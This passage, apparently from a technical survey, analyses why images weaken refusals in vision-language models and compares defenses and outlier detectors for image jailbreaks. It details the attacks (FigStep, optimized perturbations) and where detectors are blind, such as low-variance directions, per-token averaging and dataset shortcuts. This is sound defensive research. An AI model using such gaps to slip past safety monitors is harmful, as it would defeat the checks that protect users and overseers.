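Yang and colleagues also changed the gap directly, which is a much better test. In LLaVA-1.5, they found that distances between visual tokens and text embeddings were more than 30 times the distances among text embeddings. Their method, ReGap, adds a penalty during pretraining. For an image with $m$ visual tokens $v_i$ and a caption with $n$ text embeddings $t_j$, the penalty $R$ is the average squared distance over all pairs:

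$$R = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{i,j} \lVert v_i - t_j \rVert^2$$

They multiply the penalty by a constant that brings it to about the size of the ordinary training loss, then add it to that loss. Only the connector is being trained at this stage, so the penalty acts exactly where an input check would.

ReGap's penalty averages the squared distance from a visual token to every word of the caption. This equals the squared distance to the words' mean embedding, plus a constant that does not depend on the visual token. ReGap therefore pulls every visual token toward the same average embedding and does not match patches with words. For a token whose embedding has length 40, nearly all of the possible reduction in the penalty comes from shortening the embedding. Any benefit might then come from length alone, since shorter embeddings change direction more easily as they pass through the layers.

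The results below are unsafe rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The text-only column is for Vicuna before any visual training.

| Images | Text only | No defense | ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, matching photos | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| HADES, generated images | 26.1% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| HADES requests, perturbation attack | 26.1% | 59.1% | 48.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated images | 2.6% | 31.4% | 29.8% |
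| MM-SafetyBench, typographic | 2.6% | 30.4% | 25.9% |
| MM-SafetyBench, both combined | 2.6% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| FigStep | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Average | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44.8% |

ReGap's largest improvement, 16.3 points, came with matching photos and closed about 39% of the difference from the text-only rate. On average, ReGap closed only 15% of that difference, and it did almost nothing against FigStep's typographic images. Yang and colleagues report a small loss of general ability, from an average of 49.6 to 48.5 across ten benchmarks, though the individual scores they list average 47.1 and 46.5.

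ReGap did better on two other models, lowering the average from 39.5% to 30.6% for ShareGPT4V and from 54.4% to 30.1% for MiniGPT-4. But Yang and colleagues trained both on reduced data, and MiniGPT-4's average covers only HADES because the model could not follow the instructions in MM-SafetyBench or FigStep.

This is the most direct support for the causal claim, because the training changed the gap at the input and unsafe answers became less common. It also suggests that the gap is a minor cause, at least in LLaVA-1.5. Two image encoders trained to resist perturbations, SimCLIP and RobustCLIP, lowered the average slightly more than ReGap did (to 44.2% and 43.9%), although their training didn't target the gap. Combining SimCLIP with ReGap lowered the average to 33.5%, so the two probably fix partly different problems. Penalizing the gap at deeper layers instead of at the input helped little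 with photos and made results slightly worse for generated images.

### Moving hidden states back toward text

Other studies leave the weights alone and edit hidden states while the model runs. Liu, Shang and colleagues call their method Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM). They take the hidden state of the last prompt token, which the model uses to begin its answer, and apply

$$h^* = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c)$$

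where $h_o$ is the state with the real image, $h_t$ the state with text only, and $h_c$ the state with a meaningless image. The difference $h_t - h_c$ estimates what the mere presence of an image does, and adding it reverses that effect while keeping what is specific to the picture. One version computes the difference separately for each request. The other uses the main direction of the differences across a set of examples. Both edit every layer.

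LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on VLSafe fell from 61.5% to 5.4% with the shared direction and to 3.2% with a separate difference for each request. The 13-billion-parameter version's rate fell from 31.8% to 5.0% and 0.8%, respectively. General ability fell slightly in the smaller model, whose accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, went from 68.0% to about 66%.

These striking numbers are weaker evidence about distance than they seem. The examples for the shared direction came largely from harmful requests, which LLaVA usually refuses as text but often answers when an image is attached. The difference between the two states therefore includes the difference between being about to refuse and being about to answer. Adding this difference would encourage refusals even if distance from text had no effect. And if the user's image is the meaningless one, then $h_o = h_c$, and with $\alpha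 = 1$ the formula returns the text-only state.

Some of the "safe" answers are also not refusals. When asked how to hurt people with skis, the model under the per-request version at $\alpha = 1$ said it was not sure what the user meant, whereas at $\alpha = 0.7$ it refused properly.

CMRM also worked less well when Yang and colleagues ran it on their benchmarks. It lowered the average unsafe rate from 50.4% to 45.2%, about as much as ReGap, but raised the rate on FigStep from 59.0% to 62.8%. CMRM probably did better on VLSafe because VLSafe puts the whole harmful request in the text, so restoring the text-only state is enough there.

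VLM-Guard, the method of Liu, Wang and colleagues, compares hidden states for harmful and harmless typed questions and extracts the main directions in which they differ. If a new request's state points toward the harmful side, the method strengthens that component at selected layers to make a refusal more likely, rather than moving the state toward text in general. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack success fell from 34% to 6% with a blank image and from 72% to 6% on requests that need the image to make sense.

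But VLM-Guard also made the model safer on requests without images. Attack success fell from 15% to 4% on plain text requests and from 42% to 6% on typed jailbreak prompts. It seems to strengthen refusals in general, so its success does not show that images had weakened them by being far from text. Each test set had only 100 requests, and Liu, Wang and colleagues measured answer quality only by perplexity, which is how predictable the wording is. Perplexity would not reveal whether the model had started refusing harmless questions.

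### Which part of the shift matters

Adding an image changes a hidden state in many ways, most of which are needed to describe the picture. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, argue that only one component of the change affects refusals. They take the average hidden state for safe text requests and subtract the average for unsafe ones, which gives a direction $s$ from "unsafe" to "safe". For each image input they also compute the shift $m$ from a version in which a caption replaces the image. Their method, ShiftDC, then removes the part of the shift that lies along $s$:

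$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{image}} - \frac{m \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s, \qquad m = x_{\text{image}} - x_{\text{caption}}$$

The average shift had a cosine similarity with $s$ above 0.7 in successful attacks and below 0.2 in failed ones. Blank images also moved states toward "safe".

With ShiftDC, FigStep's success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 62.4% to 8.5%, and the success rate of MM-SafetyBench's typographic images fell from 69.3% to 39.7%. The model's score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about images, barely changed (30.5 to 30.4). ShiftDC corrects only part of the shift away from text, so these results suggest that overall distance from text is not what disables refusals. A detector that measures total distance would mostly measure the part of the shift that ShiftDC leaves in place.

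The caption is a confound, however, because the formula gives the corrected state exactly the caption version's position along $s$, so the model benefits from a written description of the harmful content. ECSO, an earlier defense that has the model answer from a caption when its first answer looks unsafe, reduced FigStep to 9.7%, nearly as low. Captioning might therefore account for most of the gain on typographic attacks.

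Wei and colleagues agree with Zou and colleagues that only part of the shift matters, but they disagree about what that part does. Zou and colleagues think images cause the model to represent harmful requests as safe. They trained simple classifiers on hidden states to separate safe from unsafe requests, and the classifiers were about 90% accurate for text but only 65% accurate for inputs with images. Wei and colleagues object that such tests often use requests whose harmful part appears only in the picture. Some harms, such as fraud, are harder to show in a picture than a bomb is, so the model may fail to identify what the user is asking for.

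Wei and colleagues therefore kept the harmful request in the text. Classifiers could then separate harmless requests, refused harmful requests and answered harmful requests almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model still represents the request as harmful even when it does not refuse. The classifiers may partly have detected a request's topic instead of its harmfulness, but that explains the warnings less well. Their conclusion also fits blank images better, since a blank image hides nothing about a request that is fully written out.

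They measure the effect along a "jailbreak direction", which runs from the average state of refused requests to that of answered ones. Successful attacks in the data used to define this direction are bound to score high along it, so results on other data are more useful. A direction computed from HADES separated successful from failed attacks on MM-SafetyBench, while harmless inputs stayed near zero. Adding noise to harmful pictures reduced both the shift along this direction and the success rate. Distance from text does not obviously predict these reductions, since there is no reason to expect a patch of noise to lie closer to text than a patch of a photo.

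### Damage from visual fine-tuning

Training on images may also change a language model's weights so that it forgets some of its refusals, and it would then answer harmful requests even with no image attached. Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, after finding that three vision-language models gave more harmful answers than the language models they were built on. But they used blank images in place of text-only input, so they could not separate the effect of forgetting from the effect of an image.

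Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, gave Llama 2 Chat the usual LLaVA training after filtering out unsafe text and images. Attack success on text-only benchmarks rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. These tests contained no visual tokens, so distance from text cannot account for the 44-point increase. The model also refused fewer harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 68% to 19.6%, so part of what it lost was excessive caution.

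Forgetting cannot explain everything either. After visual fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to only 1.9% of VLSafe requests sent as text, but adding blank images raised the rate to 56.9% with the same weights. The amount of forgetting probably varies with the model and the test. Most of the rise that Lee, Kim and colleagues found came from WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, where attack success went from 10.9% to 58.1%, compared with 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench.

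Studies that compare a vision-language model with its original language model mix the effect of distance from text with the effect of forgetting during visual training. The text-only figures in the ReGap table have this problem because they come from Vicuna before visual training. Some of the remaining difference may be due to forgetting, which no change to the embeddings could repair. A model like the one in the GLM-5.2 experiment, in which only the connector was trained, would give a cleaner test.

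### Ordinary images and optimized images

These explanations concern images that nobody designed to steer the model. A perturbation attack doesn't require a general weakness toward images, because the attacker can exploit whatever the optimization finds. A model can also lose its refusals without receiving any unusual embeddings, because the same approach works on text. An attacker can optimize a string of tokens to append to a request, and each token's embedding is a row of the vocabulary table, so its distance from the table is zero. Liu, Wang and colleagues included such a string among their typed jailbreak prompts, which together succeeded 42% of the time with no image.

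Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that unsafe answers with matching photos and with perturbed images are partly separate problems. MoCa, a method that adds trainable modules to every layer to align images with text, reduced unsafe answers with matching photos from 68.3% to 50.8% but left the rate for perturbed images at 59.1%. ReGap reduced both, and in MiniGPT-4 it cut the rate for perturbed images from 59.5% to 14.8%. This might be because a smaller gap leaves an optimizer less room to find effective perturbations. The images might also transfer poorly to the new connector if the attacker optimized them against the original one.

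Correcting embeddings relies on the claim that distance from text causes the loss of refusals, at least for ordinary images, and the evidence for that claim comes mainly from LLaVA-style models. Flagging perturbed images doesn't rely on it, and requires only that optimized images produce visual tokens in places where ordinary images don't. But flagging can't help when a user types a harmful request and attaches an ordinary photo, because the connector in a LLaVA-style model never processes the typed words, so its output is the same as for a harmless question about that photo.

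## How a detector scores an embedding

To build a detector at the connector output, a developer collects ordinary images, runs them through the encoder and connector, and saves the resulting visual tokens as the reference distribution. The developer then chooses a formula to measure how far a new token lies from the saved ones. When a user sends an image, the detector applies the formula to each token (576 of them in LLaVA-1.5) and combines the results into one score, which it compares with the threshold.

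Most of the formulas come from research on out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike a model's training data. Below, $z$ is one visual token, $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the reference vectors, and a higher score always means a more unusual token.

### Length, direction and nearest neighbors

The simplest score is the token's norm, $s(z) = \lVert z \rVert$. It ignores direction, so an off-manifold token with an ordinary norm passes. Ordinary norms also vary so much in LLaVA-1.5 that a threshold three standard deviations above the mean would be 178, more than four times the mean.

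A score for direction uses the cosine similarity to the closest reference vector:

$$s(z) = 1 - \max_i \cos(z, r_i)$$

The cosine distance between a token's embedding and its nearest reference vector is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. It ignores the vectors' lengths. Because it depends on a single reference vector, if one perturbed image got into the reference collection, tokens like those of that image would look normal.

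Using the $k$-th nearest reference vector instead of the nearest makes the score less sensitive to strays. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales all vectors to length 1, written $\hat z$ and $\hat r$, and uses the distance

$$s(z) = \lVert \hat z - \hat r_{(k)} \rVert$$

where $\hat r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest reference vector. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2 - 2\cos$, so with $k = 1$ this score ranks tokens exactly as the cosine score does. A larger $k$ causes trouble with rare but harmless content. Suppose $k$ is 50 and the collection contains only 20 tokens that show circuit symbols. The 50th neighbor of a new circuit symbol is then something else, and the token looks like an outlier even though the collection contains its kind.

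*Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) scores each location in an image separately by averaging the Euclidean (straight-line) distances to the $k$ nearest reference features. Doing the same with visual tokens takes a lot of memory, so a developer would probably keep only a sample of the reference tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, 10,000 images produce 5.76 million tokens, which take up about 47 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

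The reference set can also supply a threshold. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes each reference vector's distance to its own $k$-th neighbor and sorts the distances from smallest to largest. For a false positive rate of 1% with 10,000 vectors, the threshold is the 9,900th distance. If the vectors are visual tokens, the 1% rate is per token, and the rate per image can be much higher.

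### Mahalanobis distance

Straight-line distance treats all directions alike, but ordinary embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring distance in units of the reference set's own spread. The developer computes the mean $\mu$ of the reference vectors and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The score is

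$$s(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}$$

In a two-dimensional example with the mean at the origin, variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation, the point (4, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of $\sqrt{16/4} = 2$, and the point (0, 2) has one of $\sqrt{4/0.25} = 4$. The second point gets the higher score despite being half as far from the mean, because ordinary points rarely lie that far from it in that direction. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) shows the same effect in a plot where Euclidean distance misses outliers that Mahalanobis distance catches.

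The formula works best when normal vectors form a single cluster around the mean. LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens form several clusters, because its sink tokens and dead tokens each group separately. The overall mean can fall in an empty region between clusters, and a token there would get a low score despite resembling nothing in the reference set. Fitting a separate mean to each cluster and using the smallest distance as the score would avoid this.

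A harder problem is that the score can miss a large shift in one direction because it adds up deviations over all 4,096. If normal vectors follow a bell curve in each direction, their squared scores average 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90. An attack that pushes a token four standard deviations out in one direction adds only about 16 to the squared score, well within the ordinary variation. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in every direction adds 256 and is much easier to detect.

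*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) found a similar dilution in a classifier trained to sort small photographs into the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset. Photos from the related CIFAR-10 dataset served as outliers. They were farther from the mean than normal photos in the 120 directions where the features varied most, but about as far in the remaining directions, so those directions added noise to the total. The paper's fix subtracts the distance to a second distribution, fitted to all the training data regardless of class, which cancels much of what the two distances share.

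### Estimating a covariance in 4,096 dimensions

A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a developer has to estimate them all from examples. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) notes that an estimate from $n$ examples has rank at most $n - 1$, so it can show variation in at most $n - 1$ independent directions. If a developer averages each image's tokens into one vector and collects 1,000 images, the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,097 directions. The Mahalanobis distance is then undefined, because its formula divides by variance. A common workaround, the pseudoinverse, skips those directions, so the detector misses any attack that moves a token only along them.

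Having more examples than dimensions removes the division by zero, but the variance estimates can still be inaccurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the developer has 8,192 independent vectors, twice the number of dimensions. Random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. In the direction with the lowest estimate, a deviation contributes almost 12 times as much to the squared score as it should. With 100,000 vectors, the range narrows to about 0.64 to 1.45.

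This error does not show up in the reference vectors' own scores, because the estimate fits those vectors too closely. In the example with 8,192 vectors, the squared scores average about 4,096 for the reference vectors and about 8,200 for new vectors from the same distribution. A threshold based on the reference vectors would flag nearly every ordinary token, so the developer needs a separate sample of ordinary images to set it.

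Fifteen images give 8,640 tokens in LLaVA-1.5, but these are far from independent because patches of the same sky or wall resemble one another. The number and variety of images matter more than the token count. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, since the lung-scan study estimated covariances for about 10,000 dimensions in a few minutes at most on a desktop processor.

The usual remedy for a shortage of examples is *shrinkage*, which mixes the estimate $\hat\Sigma$ with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

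$$\Sigma_\rho = (1 - \rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\, I$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)/d$ is the average variance, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. Any $\rho$ above zero gives every direction some variance, so the inverse exists.

Too much shrinkage removes the advantage of Mahalanobis distance. In the two-dimensional example, the average variance is 2.125. With $\rho = 0.1$, the point (4, 0) scores 2.05 and (0, 2) scores 3.02, the same order as without shrinkage. At $\rho = 0.32$ they tie, and at $\rho = 1$ they score 2.74 and 1.37, the same order as by straight-line distance. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) chooses $\rho$ with a formula by Ledoit and Wolf that minimizes the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. The best value for catching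 attacks might be different.

Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions first. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) kept only the directions that together held 99.5% of the variance, which removed up to 90% of the dimensions. But an attack may show up only in the discarded directions. In the two-dimensional example, keeping just the first direction preserves 94% of the variance but gives the point (0, 2) a score of zero. The CIFAR result suggests that low-variance directions are mostly noise when the outliers are photos of other subjects, but it doesn't show this for perturbed images.

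### Autoencoder reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. If $g$ compresses and $h$ rebuilds, the score is the squared error:

$$s(z) = \lVert z - h(g(z)) \rVert^2$$

Training an autoencoder to rebuild ordinary inputs well does not ensure that it will rebuild unusual ones badly, which the detector relies on. In the two-dimensional example, a linear autoencoder that compresses each point to one number learns to keep the first coordinate and drop the second. The point (0, 2) then has an error of 4, while (100, 0), which is 50 standard deviations from the mean, has an error of zero. Nonlinear autoencoders are less predictable, but they can also rebuild some inputs that lie far from their training data.

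Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, used this score for jailbreak detection, although their autoencoder does not rebuild the embeddings themselves. They had GPT-4o turn written content policies into a list of harmful concepts, such as "Phishing attempts", and encoded the concepts with CLIP. For each user input, a CLIP model separate from the target encodes the text and the image, and the detector compares each embedding with the stored concepts:

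$$Z_{\text{sim}} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{E(S)\, P^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $E(S)$ is the CLIP embedding of the text or image, and each row of $P$ is one concept. The softmax turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the weights of safe inputs, so training needs no harmful examples. A large error counts as a sign of an attack.

The softmax discards some useful information, because adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the weights unchanged. An input that resembles all the harmful concepts strongly and equally gets the same weights as one that resembles none of them. The detector also changes while in use. When an input resembles the stored concepts only slightly, the system replaces the least-used concept with what is new in the input, so the same image can get a different score later.

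### Comparing two distances

All the scores so far can belong to one-class detectors, which need only normal examples. A contrastive detector also uses known attacks. It measures the distance $D$ to each group and subtracts:

$$s(z) = D_{\text{benign}}(z) - D_{\text{attack}}(z)$$

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes Representational Contrastive Scoring, a detector for vision-language models that compares Mahalanobis distances at a single layer of the language model.

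The subtraction can remove the noise that builds up over thousands of dimensions. If both groups share a covariance matrix and the detector uses squared distances, the terms that are quadratic in $z$ cancel:

$$D_{\text{benign}}^2(z) - D_{\text{attack}}^2(z) = 2\,(\mu_{\text{attack}} - \mu_{\text{benign}})^\top \Sigma^{-1} z + c$$

where $c$ does not depend on $z$. The result is an ordinary linear classifier. Only one direction affects the score, the one that best separates the known attacks from the benign examples.

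A contrastive detector may miss new kinds of attack. Suppose ordinary tokens lie about 2 units from the benign examples, and a new token lies 50 units from them and 51 from the known attacks. A one-class detector would flag the new token. Its contrastive score is $-1$, on the benign side of zero, because it is slightly closer to the benign examples than to the attacks. A system could run both kinds of detector, but it would raise more false alarms.

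### From 576 scores to one

Averaging the token scores can hide an attack that affects only a few tokens. Suppose ordinary tokens score about 1 and an attack raises the scores of 15 of an image's 576 tokens to 10. The image's average rises only to 1.23, which may be within the normal variation between photos.

The maximum would catch this attack easily, but it gives every token a chance to cause a false alarm. If 0.1% of ordinary tokens exceed the threshold and tokens are independent, the share of benign images with at least one such token is

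$$1 - 0.999^{576} \approx 0.44$$

To flag only 1% of benign images, the false-alarm rate per token would have to be about one in 57,000. But neighboring patches are similar, so false alarms cluster in the same images, and the share of benign images flagged is probably below 44%. A developer can avoid the independence assumption by finding the highest token score in each of many ordinary images and setting the threshold from those scores.

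Some rules compromise between the two. Averaging only the highest 5% of scores, or 29 tokens, gives 5.7 in the example with 15 affected tokens, compared with about 1 for an ordinary image. Another rule flags an image only when at least three tokens exceed the threshold. If the tokens are independent, this lowers the false positive rate from 44% to about 2%, but an unusual texture that covers several patches would still trigger a false positive.

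### How many tokens an attack depends on

The best way to combine the scores depends on how many tokens an attack changes. Two research groups studied which tokens matter in perturbation attacks.

Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, developed a defense called ASTRA. For each of 16 perturbed images, they masked a random selection of the visual tokens and recorded the probability the model assigned to an answer beginning with "Sure". They repeated this 96 times with different selections. They estimated each token's influence by fitting a linear model with Lasso, a regression method that sets many of the weights to zero. They kept the 15 tokens with the highest weights.

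ASTRA compares the language model's hidden states with and without those 15 tokens, and averages the differences into a direction that represents the attack. When the model generates an answer, ASTRA subtracts some of this direction from the model's hidden states. On Qwen2-VL with the smallest perturbations, attack success was 67.3% with no defense and 6.1% with ASTRA. A direction computed by comparing the whole image with an empty one lowered it only to 46.8%. The difference between the two directions was much smaller for unlimited perturbations, where attack success was 15.5% with the selected tokens and 22.7% with the whole image.

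This suggests that the selected tokens carry a cleaner signal of the attack than the whole image does, but it doesn't show that the attack is confined to 15 tokens. The researchers chose that number, and a Lasso fit to 96 measurements generally gives nonzero weights to at most 96 tokens, however many matter. The whole-image direction also includes the ordinary content of the photos, which could explain part of its poor performance.

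Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, tested the concentration more directly, at the connector output. They took an image that forces Qwen2-VL to produce a specific string, replaced a short run of its visual tokens with zeros, and measured whether the attack still worked, repeating this along the whole sequence. At most positions the attack's success rate stayed about the same, but in a few narrow stretches it dropped sharply. They saw the same pattern with a jailbreak image.

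Their defense, Gradient Token Masking, looks for such tokens in each new image. It scores a visual token $e_j$ by how strongly a small change to it would affect the length of $\mathbf{h}_1$, the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the first word of its answer:

$$s_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert \mathbf{h}_1 \rVert_2 \big\rVert_2$$

The defense sets the highest-scoring 5% of tokens to zero before the model answers. This cut the success rate of perturbation jailbreaks from between 68% and 97% to less than 1%. Zeroing tokens also removes useful information. The paper's main text describes "virtually no performance degradation" on MM-Vet, but in an appendix Qwen2-VL's score falls from 62.3 to 56.8. On HR-Bench-4K, a set of questions about tiny details in large images, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 61.8%.

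Both studies measure how much tokens influence the model's output, not how far they lie from a reference distribution. A token that lies among ordinary ones can strongly affect the answer, and a distant token may have no effect. The masking experiment shows only that the attack needs certain tokens. The perturbation may have shifted all the others too, and optimized images can be so fragile that removing any important piece makes the attack fail. Nobody appears to have checked whether the influential tokens are also outliers at the connector output, as a distance-based detector would need them to be.

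*SafePTR* (2025) chooses visual and text tokens by their distance from a written safety instruction. It removes the most distant ones in a few early-to-middle layers and restores harmless features in later layers. Because it compares hidden states with that instruction, it doesn't show how tokens would rank at the input when compared with tokens from ordinary images.

For perturbation attacks, averaging the highest few percent of token scores therefore seems a reasonable starting point. Other image jailbreaks may need a different rule. In a blank image, for example, all patches are alike, so averaging all the token scores should work at least as well.

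### Where to place the check

A developer can use most of these scores at several points in the model. The table compares four of those points, with vector sizes for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

| Place | What the detector reads | Includes the typed request? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate CLIP model | Usually one vector for the image | Only if the detector encodes the text too |
| The model's own image encoder | 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers | No |
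| Connector output | 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers | No |
| Middle layer, last prompt token | One vector of 4,096 numbers | Yes |

The detector of Nian and colleagues uses a separate encoder and needs no access to the target model, so it also works with models available only through an online service. But it may miss a perturbation made for the target's encoder, since an image that produces unusual embeddings there can produce ordinary ones in the separate encoder.

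The model's own encoder avoids this mismatch. In LLaVA-1.5, the connector computes each visual token from only one encoder vector, so the tokens contain no information that the encoder's vectors lack, and they occupy a region with at most 1,024 dimensions inside their 4,096-dimensional space. A covariance matrix for the encoder's vectors has about 525,000 distinct entries, one-sixteenth as many as one for the connector's output, so a developer needs fewer images to estimate it well.

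Distances between connector outputs are closer to what affects the language model than distances between encoder outputs. The connector enlarges some differences between encoder vectors and shrinks others, so a change that looks small at the encoder can be large by the time it reaches the language model. Only the connector output can be compared directly with text embeddings. But it also has more dimensions, and no published test seems to have shown whether either advantage makes up for that.

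A detector at either of these two places has no access to the user's request. A detector in a middle layer can take the request into account, but only if it reads the right token. These language models process tokens in one direction, so each token's hidden state reflects only that token and the ones before it. When the image precedes the question, the hidden states of the visual tokens contain nothing about the question. The hidden state of the last prompt token can reflect both the image and the question, and because it is a single vector, the detector doesn't need to combine scores from several tokens.

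*Revisiting JBShield* reports that detectors using Mahalanobis distance on hidden states typically read one layer and one token position. The paper also describes RTV, a detector that measures how far the hidden states at several layers and token positions point in directions associated with refusal, and then applies Mahalanobis distance to those measurements. Using only a few measurements makes the covariance much easier to estimate, but RTV cannot detect changes in the hidden states that do not affect these measurements.

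A check in a middle layer takes more compute and is harder to interpret. An unusual state at the last token could come from the image, the wording of the request or their combination, whereas an unusual score at the connector output can only come from the image.

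## How well outlier detectors separate jailbreaks from ordinary inputs

In published tests, several jailbreak detectors reach AUROCs above 0.95, and some come close to 1. Many of these tests take all their benign inputs from one dataset and all their attacks from others, so a detector can do well just by recognizing the dataset. Detectors do worse when researchers add unfamiliar kinds of benign inputs. None of the tests scores the connector output itself.

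### JailDAM on a single benign dataset

JailDAM, a detector by Nian and colleagues, scores CLIP embeddings with an autoencoder fitted only to benign inputs. They tested it on 218 benign inputs, all from MM-Vet, and 528 attacks from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K. Of the 28,000 attacks in the full JailBreakV-28K collection, 20,000 use jailbreak prompts developed for text-only models. JailDAM's overall AUROC was 0.955, compared with 0.851 for the best competitor, GradSafe, which uses a model's gradients.

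Some of JailDAM's performance came from updating the concept list during the test. On FigStep, its AUROC was 0.838 without updates and 0.945 with them. The paper's main results give 0.961 for the same benchmark, and its two figures for JailBreakV-28K differ more, at 0.873 and 0.947. About 71% of the test inputs were attacks, so there were many attacks to update the list from. In ordinary use, most inputs are harmless, so the list would adapt mainly to those and the improvement might be smaller.

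### A plain distance score does better

Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, tried two much simpler detectors on JailDAM's setup, one based on Mahalanobis distance and the other on distances to the three nearest benign examples. They fitted both to 414 benign inputs from a later version of MM-Vet and tested them on the rest of that dataset and the same three attack benchmarks.

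They applied each detector to the hidden state at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.6, about halfway through the model, and separately to an embedding from FLAVA, another model that encodes images and text together. The table gives AUROCs, with JailDAM's own published figures for comparison.

| Detector | Representation | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | CLIP embeddings | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.947 | 0.955 |
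| Nearest neighbors | LLaVA hidden state | 0.952 | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.964 |
| Mahalanobis | LLaVA hidden state | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Nearest neighbors | FLAVA embedding | 0.855 | 0.908 | 0.950 | 0.887 |
| Mahalanobis | FLAVA embedding | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.977 |

The Mahalanobis detector on LLaVA was nearly perfect, even though it was fitted on only 414 examples. The same formula reached 0.977 with embeddings from FLAVA, which contain nothing learned from refusal training because FLAVA does not answer requests. A detector evidently needs very little information about safety to do well on this test.

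### What happens with unfamiliar benign inputs

Hua and colleagues then tested whether JailDAM could tell attacks from kinds of benign input it hadn't been trained on. They trained it on 80% of MM-Vet and first tested it on the remaining 20% and the attacks in MM-SafetyBench. Its AUROC was 0.91, and its precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, was 0.95. They then added two new kinds of benign input, questions about medical images from the VQA-RAD dataset and ordinary text instructions with no image. Without retraining, AUROC fell to 0.71 and precision to 0.57, though JailDAM still caught about 95% of the attacks.

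Precision fell partly because there were more benign inputs, each of which could trigger a false alarm. AUROC does not depend on the ratio of attacks to benign inputs, so its fall is better evidence that JailDAM ranks the new inputs badly. The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for the held-out MM-Vet inputs, 0.158 for the attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions, so harmless questions about scans looked slightly more suspicious on average than jailbreaks. The text-only instructions caused less trouble because their errors stayed low.

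JailDAM flags inputs as malicious when they merely come from a different dataset. Its autoencoder was trained on MM-Vet inputs, and in the original test every input from outside MM-Vet was an attack. The benchmarks differ in many ways unrelated to harm. For instance, FigStep's images share one layout, and its typed prompts all ask for much the same thing.

A detector that did nothing but recognize MM-Vet would have an AUROC of 1 in the original test. Suppose that unfamiliar inputs then replaced half of the benign ones and scored just like attacks. The detector would rank every pair with an MM-Vet input correctly and guess on the rest, so its AUROC would be

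$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

JailDAM's fall from 0.91 to 0.71 is of similar size.

The problem extends beyond JailDAM. Hua and colleagues plotted LLaVA's hidden states along their two directions of greatest variation. Benign inputs and attacks formed separate clusters when the plot showed the data from JailDAM's test, but they overlapped substantially when it included more datasets. The near-perfect Mahalanobis detector was also a one-class detector fitted to a single dataset, and Hua and colleagues do not report its performance on medical images.

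### Fitting the detector to attacks as well

Hua and colleagues' own contrastive detector, Representational Contrastive Scoring, reads the hidden state of the last prompt token at a middle layer. To choose the layer, they ran 100 pairs of nearly identical requests through the model, one harmless and one harmful in each pair, and looked for the layers that best separated the two kinds. In one pair, the harmless request was about sniping deals on a shopping site and the harmful one was about sniping a person there.

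A small network then reduces the hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 256. Its training keeps examples from the same dataset close together and pushes the average benign example away from the average attack. One version of the detector uses Mahalanobis distances in this smaller space, and the other uses the distance to the 50th-nearest neighbor.

The training set had 1,000 benign inputs and 1,000 attacks. The test set drew its benign inputs from three new sources: XSTest and FigTxt, which are text-only and contain both harmless and harmful requests, and VizWiz, which contains photos and questions from blind people. The test attacks included 200 perturbed images and 150 inputs from FigStep. Neither type was named among the training attacks, but FigStep may have resembled some of them, because they included images related to the harmful request. Such images can be typographic like FigStep's,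 as some in MM-SafetyBench are.

The table shows averages over 20 training runs for the contrastive detectors, at whichever of the three reported layers had the highest AUROC.

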